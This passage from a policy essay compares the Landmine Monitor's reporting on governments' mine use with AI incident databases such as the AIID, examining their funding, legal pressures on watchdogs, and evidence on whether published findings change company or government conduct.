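Other states parties welcomed Yemen's openness and asked it to report by the end of March 2014 on who was responsible and when it would clear the land. Yemen's interim report that spring mentioned an investigation by military prosecutors. Then Houthi forces seized Sana'a, a much larger war began, and no final report seems to have appeared. By April 2017 the treaty's president was calling for an immediate end to landmine use in Yemen, in a statement listed by UNODA.

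Polite pressure probably works best on a government that can blame its predecessors. Admitting an offence was easier for Yemen than for Uganda because Saleh had left office in 2012 and the new government had broken up the Republican Guard, so the offence was largely a rival's. Uganda's government would have had to accuse an army that still served the same president.

In both cases, friendly treatment kept the government talking but left it in charge of the investigation. A formal fact-finding mission under the treaty might have preserved some evidence, but neither case led to one. A government accused of laying mines could reasonably conclude that it can gain time by promising an inquiry.

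### Who pays for the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) was first backed by Partnership on AI, which is close to the companies whose products the database covers. The partnership's board includes people from Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as well as from civil liberties groups, foundations and universities. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which now runs the archive, has three voting board members, all with university posts. Two of them also have ties to firms that advise on AI risk or testing.

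Foundations have funded some of the Responsible AI Collaborative's work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant of $100,000. Its main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Granted AI's grants directory profile, *Responsible Ai Collaborative*, lists $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation in 2022. The collaborative has also received an award from the Mozilla Foundation's technology fund.

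None of this proves that a donor has influenced a record, and the archive contains many incidents involving companies with links to its backers. But the sums are small compared with the Monitor's, and grants run out. In July 2022 the new non-profit celebrated reaching full staffing. *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022) listed eight full-time and part-time staff, four of them engineers. The AI Incident Database now lists all four engineers under the Digital Safety Research Institute. Apart from the board, the collaborative's own list now includes only Sean McGregor, the executive director, and Daniel Atherton, the lead editor.

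The engineers have moved to UL Research Institutes, a non-profit whose commercial sister company sells safety testing and certification. This connection raises less concern about independence than one with an AI developer would, but the archive could lose most of its engineering support through another organisation's decision.

By early 2026, heavy use had made the AI Incident Database (AIID) expensive to run. McGregor (2026) reports in *Funding the AIID* that it had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and that in November alone it transferred enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. In December, traffic exceeded the free capacity of its servers. McGregor suspects that some of the "users" were AI agents.

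McGregor does not think philanthropic grants suit routine maintenance, and hopes for steady money from companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. The collaborative planned a one-year trial with a few of these companies, led by Trustible. Sponsors would get "direct input into the development of the database", along with early and guaranteed access to its data.

These firms don't build the large AI models, so they have little reason to hide the failures of the companies that do. They would probably be more inclined to exaggerate those failures, because frightening incidents help sell compliance software. They might also want the archive's categories to match their products. Companies worried about lawsuits are more likely to buy those products than benefits claimants whom an algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud, but the archive needs to cover the harms that concern both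 groups.

How much this matters depends on what "direct input" means. Sponsors do no harm by suggesting a better search tool, but they would become part of the editorial process if they influenced which incidents count. The collaborative could settle the question by publishing the sponsorship agreements, including the amounts, and keeping sponsors out of decisions about records. It could also give everyone the data at the same time, though it would then have less to sell.

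*AI Incident Monitoring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends funding from a broad set of international sources to reduce the risk of bias. This is close to the Monitor's model, and McGregor includes government support among possible sources. Governments that do not host a leading AI company might be good donors, for much the same reason that Norway was. But they also use AI, and some of the worst cases in the archive concern public agencies.

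An organisation funded by a government can still challenge it. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to raise about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people on welfare, according to ICAAD, a human rights group. Officials had received internal legal advice against the scheme before it started. It ended only after a court challenge by Victoria Legal Aid, which gets most of its money from the state and federal governments. Victoria Legal Aid had a legal duty to act for its clients whoever was paying, which a small sponsored archive lacks.

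### Blame and company cooperation

The AIID wants the companies it covers to cooperate, which affects what it asks of them. As McGregor wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), companies are in the best position to record AI incidents but fear that a frank internal record will help someone sue them. McGregor advises them to collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn these into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. McGregor also wants a "blameless" reporting culture like aviation's.

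This advice is sensible for preventing repeated accidents, but it is odd for anyone who hopes the AIID will do for AI what the Monitor did for mines, because the ICBL's method was to assign blame publicly. Someone injured by a product might also wonder why an independent monitor was helping the manufacturer limit its liability.

American aviation separates these jobs. NASA runs a confidential system for pilots to report their own mistakes, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. AI could have a similar division, with one body that companies trust with candid reports and another that names companies that break their promises. The AIID's approach is better suited to the first job, although its database is public.

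### Legal demands on AI watchdogs

Governments seldom sue foreign NGOs over critical reports. AI companies can go to court much more easily, and their legal action has already affected small watchdogs.

In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plans to restructure, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised those plans. They included The Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety promises, and Encode, a policy group that had campaigned for California's SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who said it also demanded private messages about the bill.

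OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its critics, and pointed out that Encode had filed a brief in the case on Musk's side. Both groups said Musk did not fund them.

The question about money was fair. A watchdog that wants companies to be open should disclose who funds it, and Gourevitch, Lake and Stein's book treats financial transparency as an ordinary way of earning trust. A demand for messages is different because it can frighten employees into silence, as Alabama's subpoena of OpenAI might. The watchdog then loses its best source, even if a judge later narrows the demand.

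Legal action can also harm a monitoring group regardless of its merits. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover the group after the subpoena. Answering even one letter may force a group with a handful of staff to stop its research, whereas a large company can treat a year of legal argument as a routine expense.

Watchdogs could remove one reason for such demands by publishing their donors and the amounts before anyone asks. They could also share a legal defence fund. Most AI trackers work alone, whereas the landmine campaign was a coalition, so a small national group that got into trouble had some protection from the backing of Human Rights Watch and more than a thousand other organisations.

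### Access to official AI bodies

People from the AIID take part in official meetings. McGregor spoke at a workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the US standards agency, in May 2026. The slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), argue that accident data is politically difficult to collect because it can also support liability claims. McGregor and board member Heather Frase also belong to the OECD's network of AI experts, and McGregor says the AIID helped lay the foundations of the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents.

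This gives the archive a real say in how officials define an incident, but no occasion on which a company or government has to explain a particular one. The landmine campaign could question Ecuador because Ecuador had filed a number, its delegation was in the room, and other governments were listening. No AI body yet combines those conditions. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting, but McGregor describes its starting points as voluntary.

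The largest gathering so far was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. ICAAD reports that it drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries and over 1,500 written submissions. It ended without a negotiated text. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of its chairs, said the world had enough principles for AI but lacked practical ways to carry them out.

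ICAAD concludes that governments and foundations should pay civil society groups to monitor AI and take cases to court. It would benefit from such funding itself, but its examples are good. Journalists, lawyers and the affected families exposed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and newsrooms and a local privacy coalition in Colorado revealed how police had misused a network of number-plate cameras.

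The second dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. Its organisers could set aside a session for governments to answer questions about AI systems they run themselves, based on a short written account each had filed beforehand. Many governments would probably decline at first. Several of the governments that had to explain their landmines in the early 2000s were also reluctant, but they had signed a treaty that required them to report the figures.

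## Whether published findings change conduct

The Monitor cannot fine a government or stop an army from laying mines. Its reports change conduct only if somebody who controls the mines decides they are no longer worth the trouble of keeping. AI trackers likewise cannot force companies to act, and so far there is much less evidence that anyone has changed a product because of them.

### From a report to a decision

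The Monitor published its report each year for the annual meeting of the landmine treaty's members, so diplomats could arrive knowing which countries it named. Campaigners questioned those countries at the meeting or in the committees that met between annual meetings. Other governments sometimes took up the questions, as they did over Ecuador's retained mines. Questions from governments probably mattered most, because a delegation can ignore a campaigner more easily than a government whose vote or aid it may need.

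The campaign also set earlier deadlines of its own. In November 2000 it challenged governments to finish destroying their stockpiles by September 2001, although the treaty's first deadlines were in 2003.

The campaign got some of its requests into official plans. For example, it wanted governments to explain what they did with the mines they kept for training. Action 54 of the Nairobi Action Plan, which the treaty's members adopted at a 2004 review conference, asks governments to report why they need these mines and how they have used them. More governments then began to do so, according to Mary Wareham's chapter in Borrie and Martin Randin.

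National laws changed more slowly. The treaty obliges its members to pass laws that enforce the ban, and campaigners commented on drafts and sometimes helped to write them. The Monitor found such laws in 14 member countries in 1999 and in 44 by 2005. Some of that increase must reflect new members, and 44 was only 30% of the 147 members at the time.

Publication also affected a separate agreement, a 1996 protocol that restricts mines without banning them. Its members used to file confidential yearly reports. They eventually made the reports public, partly because the Monitor's researchers kept obtaining them and publishing their contents, and partly because the Mine Ban Treaty's open reports set an example.

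### Turkmenistan, Egypt and Angola

Turkmenistan gave up 572,200 mines, which it had declared as 69,200, in one of the ICBL's clearest successes. It decided in 2003 to keep the mines, but after the ICBL and other states in the treaty objected, it promised the next year to destroy them.

Turkmenistan reversed its decision soon after the criticism, and no other reason is obvious. But it gave up little by doing so, because it was not at war and no training programme needs half a million mines.

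Egypt, which has never joined the treaty, had claimed for years that it stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1984 and producing them in 1988. The Monitor repeatedly asked it to say so formally and in public. Egypt refused until 2004, when it made the statement at the Nairobi conference and the Monitor took it off the list of producers. The Monitor obtained similar policies from Finland, Israel and Poland, none of which belonged to the treaty at the time.

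If Egypt's dates are right, it stopped producing mines four years before the campaign existed, so the Monitor didn't cause the halt. But the Monitor did turn a private assurance into a public one, which Egypt would find harder to abandon quietly. The Monitor knew of no Egyptian law or decree that put the commitment into effect.

Angola's government was fighting a civil war and had more to gain from using mines than it had to lose from criticism at a meeting in Geneva. Its officials had already admitted the use, so better evidence would not have helped. The peace agreements of April 2002 seem to have done more to end its forces' mine-laying than the campaign's public condemnation did.

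Nearly all these accounts come from Wareham, who ran the Monitor's research, so they may omit efforts that failed without anyone noticing. Wareham acknowledges that influence is hard to prove, because governments sometimes change a policy without saying why and officials use the Monitor's findings without crediting them. Wareham attributes the worldwide fall in mine use to the international reaction against mines and the end of several wars, rather than to the ICBL's own activities.

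Elsewhere Wareham claims more than the evidence supports. Ten countries outside the treaty, including China, Russia and the United States, introduced or extended bans on exporting mines, and Wareham writes that the Monitor's tracking "undoubtedly" influenced governments like these. It may have, but some of the bans were renewals of old ones, and a government gives up little by banning exports when hardly anyone is buying mines.

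The cases of Ecuador and Turkmenistan are more convincing because each has a documented sequence of an official figure, a public objection and then a new decision. Private pressure from an ally could still explain the new decisions, but an outsider can at least check the order of events.

### Research on naming and shaming

Case histories can't show what a government would have done if nobody had criticised it. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many countries, mostly on human rights rather than weapons.

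*Shaming and Blaming* uses data on public criticism of governments by more than 400 international human rights organisations. Criticism alone was not enough, but governments improved their practices when it was combined with pressure from other states, organisations or individuals, or when human rights organisations also had a presence inside the country. In a summary for the website OpenGlobalRights, the researchers add that these organisations are useful partly because they get others to apply pressure.

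This fits the landmine campaign well. In its early years, the campaign had local researchers in dozens of countries and friendly governments that would ask other delegations awkward questions. It still has the friendly governments, but far fewer researchers.

Who does the criticising also matters. When governments review one another's human rights records at the UN, they are more likely to accept a recommendation from a friendly state than the same recommendation from another country, though accepting it doesn't mean they will carry it out. *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (Schoner, 2023) proposes a related theory that an official ruling against a repressive government for violating someone's rights may do some good if civil society groups publicise it.

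An essay in Public Seminar argues that shaming often backfires, and one plausible reason is that a leader can present foreign criticism as an attack on the nation. *For better or worse* compares criticism with praise. Countries that received only one of the two tended to have worse human rights protection afterwards. Countries that received both tended to have better protection, and the more they received, the better it was. The article attributes this to the mixture helping officials understand what a treaty requires of them.

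That may be right, but the result for praise alone is a reason for caution. Praise is unlikely to cause torture. More likely, a country that receives only praise has just had an unusually good year, and its record then slips back towards normal.

Chance variation can make criticism look effective when it isn't. Suppose that each of 100 governments commits 20 abuses a year on average, but the number varies by chance between 10 and 30. A monitor publishes a list of the ten worst, which averaged 28 abuses that year. The next year those ten will probably average about 20, a fall of 29%, even if the list had no effect.

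Selection can also hide a real effect. Human rights groups focus most on countries where conditions are getting worse. If abuses in a new war would have risen from 100 to 200, and international criticism held them to 150, a simple before-and-after comparison would show a 50% increase despite the criticism. Researchers can compare each criticised country with a similar one that was not criticised, but groups usually have a reason for criticising one and not the other, and that reason may be missing from the data.

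Ratings and audits are somewhat easier to evaluate when others can repeat their measurements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites two encouraging cases. Injuries to US miners fell after mine operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings, and some AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. Both cases measured the harm itself rather than what the organisation said about it. A before-and-after comparison still needs similar organisations that faced no such disclosure, because injuries and error rates might have been falling everywhere.

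### When governments decide they need mines

The Monitor's 2026 report found new use of antipersonnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, according to ABC News. It also found new use by armed groups in 12 other countries, and by an unidentified party along the border between Thailand and Cambodia.

Russia and Myanmar never accepted the ban. In Myanmar, the army and the militias fighting it use mines widely, and almost two-thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination. Myanmar's government praised the Monitor's first report in 1999, but 27 years of further reporting have not stopped its army from using mines.

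Non-state armed groups cannot join the Mine Ban Treaty, but some have given up mines anyway. By 2006, 27 had signed a pledge organised by Geneva Call, an organisation that negotiates with rebels. As Wareham observes, it is probably easier to document what such groups do with mines than to persuade them to give mines up.

The five withdrawals are a harder test of monitoring than Russia's conduct, because these governments had accepted the rule. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all next to or near Russia, cited the "security situation in our region". Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland and Poland were among the countries that had promised not to produce mines after the Monitor worked to obtain those promises, so even a formal public commitment can be temporary.

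Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty during the period that the 2026 report covers, so the net loss was only two members. But the five states that left have a much more obvious military use for mines than the Marshall Islands and Tonga do.

One can read the withdrawals as a modest success for monitoring. The five governments gave notice and left openly instead of staying in and laying mines in secret, which suggests that they did not want to be caught breaking the treaty. But these are European democracies that might have followed the legal route anyway. The Monitor has also spent more than 25 years documenting what mines do to civilians, so the governments did not leave for lack of information. They expected mines to help deter an invasion, and their neighbours were making the same choice.

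Ukraine instead announced that it had suspended the treaty during the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Their objections have not stopped Ukraine from using mines, but they may make it harder for the next government that goes to war to cite Ukraine as a precedent.

Once a government has decided that a ban costs too much, a monitor is unlikely to talk it out of that view with another casualty table. It can still do useful work:

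- It can put the same questions to countries that have left as to those that have stayed, such as whether they have bought, made or laid mines. A government that has left the treaty but laid nothing still has a decision to make.
- It can press for damage control. An army that insists on mining a border may still agree to fence the area and keep accurate maps for the people who will have to clear it.
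- It can direct help to victims and clearance teams, whoever laid the mines. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of the 2026 report, used its figures to argue that Syria must "radically scale up" its capacity to clear them.
- It can keep a record that a later government might use. Yemen admitted its violation only after a change of president.

This reduces the harm that follows when governments abandon the ban, though it does not enforce the ban. For a farmer in Syria, that reduction may matter more than which governments have signed which treaties.

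### Who responds to an AI incident

The AI Incident Database has tried to get the companies it names to explain what went wrong, in the hope that others could avoid the same mistake. Since the beginning of 2023, its editors have tagged official responses, meaning public statements by an organisation that allegedly developed or deployed the system involved.

Publishing findings about AI harms has mostly not changed conduct. *From Incidents to Insights* examined 962 incidents from a database and found 163 reports tagged as responses, attached to 48 incidents. Only five of the 163 met the database's definition of a response, and it appears that no company had submitted any of them. Most of the others recorded what victims, politicians or campaigners had said, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist. In those answers, companies often blamed someone else. For example, the publisher of *Sports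 Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented names, said that a contractor had assured it that humans wrote them.

Microsoft's and Google's official responses to their chatbots' failures had little technical content. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, and Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images. Both companies said they would learn and improve, but neither explained what it had learned or what it would do differently.

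The study also suggests that companies take harm to organisations more seriously than harm to ordinary users. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay offended users but opened an inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. The pattern is plausible, but two incidents are weak evidence for it, and they differed in other ways.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* used a language model to list any responses described in one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. This produced at least one response for 6,902 entries, or 71%. That share is compatible with the earlier count of five official responses in 962 incidents because the newer study counts much more, including police investigations, lawsuits, new rules and promises.

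The model then gave each entry up to five labels. The ranges below cover the three databases:

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Action by courts, police, regulators or lawmakers | 34–45% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system, or limiting its use | 20–25% |
| Compensation, other payments or limits on sales | 13–16% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3–4% |

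Outsiders account for much of this activity, and only a court or regulator can compel a company to withdraw a feature. Quiet technical fixes may make up a much larger share than the table suggests, since companies rarely announce them and newspapers prefer to cover lawsuits. Denial is probably undercounted too, because articles are seldom written about companies that say nothing.

The study does not measure whether any response worked, or even whether it happened as reported. It used only the first article linked to each incident. Early articles are useful for finding promises and newly opened investigations, but they appear before most trials end and before anyone can tell whether a repair has lasted. In a check of 375 extracted statements, 87% were faithful to the article. Most of the rest had dropped a qualification or an attribution, so the data may present some company claims as facts.

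### What companies tell investors

Company filings are another place to look for a reaction to published findings. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose material risks to investors, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If a public record of AI harm put companies under financial pressure, some of those harms should appear in their filings.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for them. They started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and could match 307 to a US-listed company. For each, they read the company's annual, quarterly and special filings over the following 12 months and recorded the most specific mention they found:

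| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence of it, such as a lawsuit | 3 |
| Only a general warning about similar technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Even among the general warnings, only 84 of the 278 concerned both the right technology and the right kind of harm. The incidents that companies did disclose had usually cost them a lot of money or led to formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless-car business, Cruise.

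Severity seemed to make little difference. The filings identified only two of the 42 most severe incidents, either directly or through a legal consequence. The whole sample contained seven such disclosures, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect of severity. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents, but excluding the five companies with the most incidents changed the overall result only slightly.

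The study shows that publication in the AIID is rarely followed by a specific public admission of this kind. It does not show that the companies broke the law, because an incident can ruin someone's life and still be immaterial to a company worth trillions of dollars. It is also weak evidence about safety, since a company can repair a product without telling investors, or warn them without repairing it.

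Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents from three databases and asked an easier question, whether the company's filings mentioned that type of risk at all. For half of the incidents, the filings did not mention it before or afterwards. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in 2% of cases of harm to society, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

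In their results, the share of incidents whose risk type was missing from company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies probably wrote more about AI mainly because everyone was using and discussing it more, rather than because they were learning from incidents. They began to mention many kinds of AI risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, and when a filing had not covered an incident's risk type, the next filing added it only 9% of the time. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found a similar rise across more than 7,000 companies, with the share that mentioned AI risk in their filings going from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, often in generic terms.

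### Product changes and official uses

Companies and public bodies do sometimes change what they do after an AI incident. These cases come from Allmendinger and colleagues, *From Incidents to Insights* and *When AI Fails, What's Next?*:

| What changed | What came before |
|---|---|
| Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles | An accident in October 2023 |
| Facebook shut down its face recognition in November 2021 | A court had approved a $650 million privacy settlement eight months earlier |
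| OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in 2023 and restored it after fixing several violations | A data breach, then an order from Italy's data protection authority |
| Detroit police changed how they use facial recognition | Three false arrests and a successful lawsuit |
| New Jersey promised new laws on AI-generated nude images | Fake nudes of pupils at a high school, and a campaign by a 14-year-old student and her mother |

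Incident databases cover events like these, but none of these accounts credits a database with the change. In New Jersey, parents wrote to one another and pressed the school, the police investigated, and newspapers in the United States and Britain reported the story. The student and her mother met lawmakers, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. The AIID collected 21 reports of these reactions and is a good record of how public pressure built up, but the pressure came from the people in the reports.

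A collection of articles could still have an effect that single articles don't, by showing that something keeps happening. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, journalists pointed out that it was the third reported crash of a Tesla on Autopilot into a parked emergency vehicle, and they blamed Tesla instead of the driver. A third similar crash looks less like a driver's mistake and more like a fault in the product. Anyone can now find repeated incidents in the AIID in a few minutes, which ought to help lawyers and regulators, though it is hard to know how often they use it.

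Researchers' use of the AIID is much easier to trace, since they cite their data. Chincholikar and Chawla depend on it for their list of incidents, as do many other studies. An undergraduate machine learning course also used the archive, and *From Incidents to Insights* reports that the students finished with a better understanding of AI harms and a greater sense of urgency about them. Some of these students may go on to build AI systems, but how they feel at the end of a course is weak evidence of how they will design products later.

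Official bodies have also taken up the idea of collecting incidents. McGregor says that the AIID helped lay the foundations of the OECD's reporting framework. In the United States, the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has called for a national database to which companies could report incidents. The Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI are among the supporters of such a database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). It seems to be needed, as *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) studied 202 incidents and found that AI developers and users reported too little. If anything, support for a new database suggests that people in the field find the existing ones insufficient. It is not evidence that those databases have made any product safer.

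To claim that it influenced a particular decision, a tracker would need a record like the one Ecuador left: a published finding, a question to the company, an answer, and a change that outsiders can confirm. AI trackers usually have the published finding and sometimes the confirmable change. Without the question and the answer, they cannot tell whether a company was responding to them, to a newspaper or to its own engineers.

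Groups that monitor AI harms could also run an experiment, which the landmine campaign never really could. Suppose the AI Incident Database publishes 200 new records, picks 100 at random, and writes to the developers in those cases immediately to ask what they have changed. It writes to the rest six months later. Just before the second batch of letters goes out, someone who doesn't know which developers have been contacted checks all 200 cases for a documented change. If 30 developers in the early group had made one, against 20 in the other, the letters would seem to have raised the rate by ten percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points, so chance could explain the difference. With 400 records in each group, the margin would be about 6 points, and the same ten-point difference would be fairly good evidence that writing to developers leads them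 to make changes.
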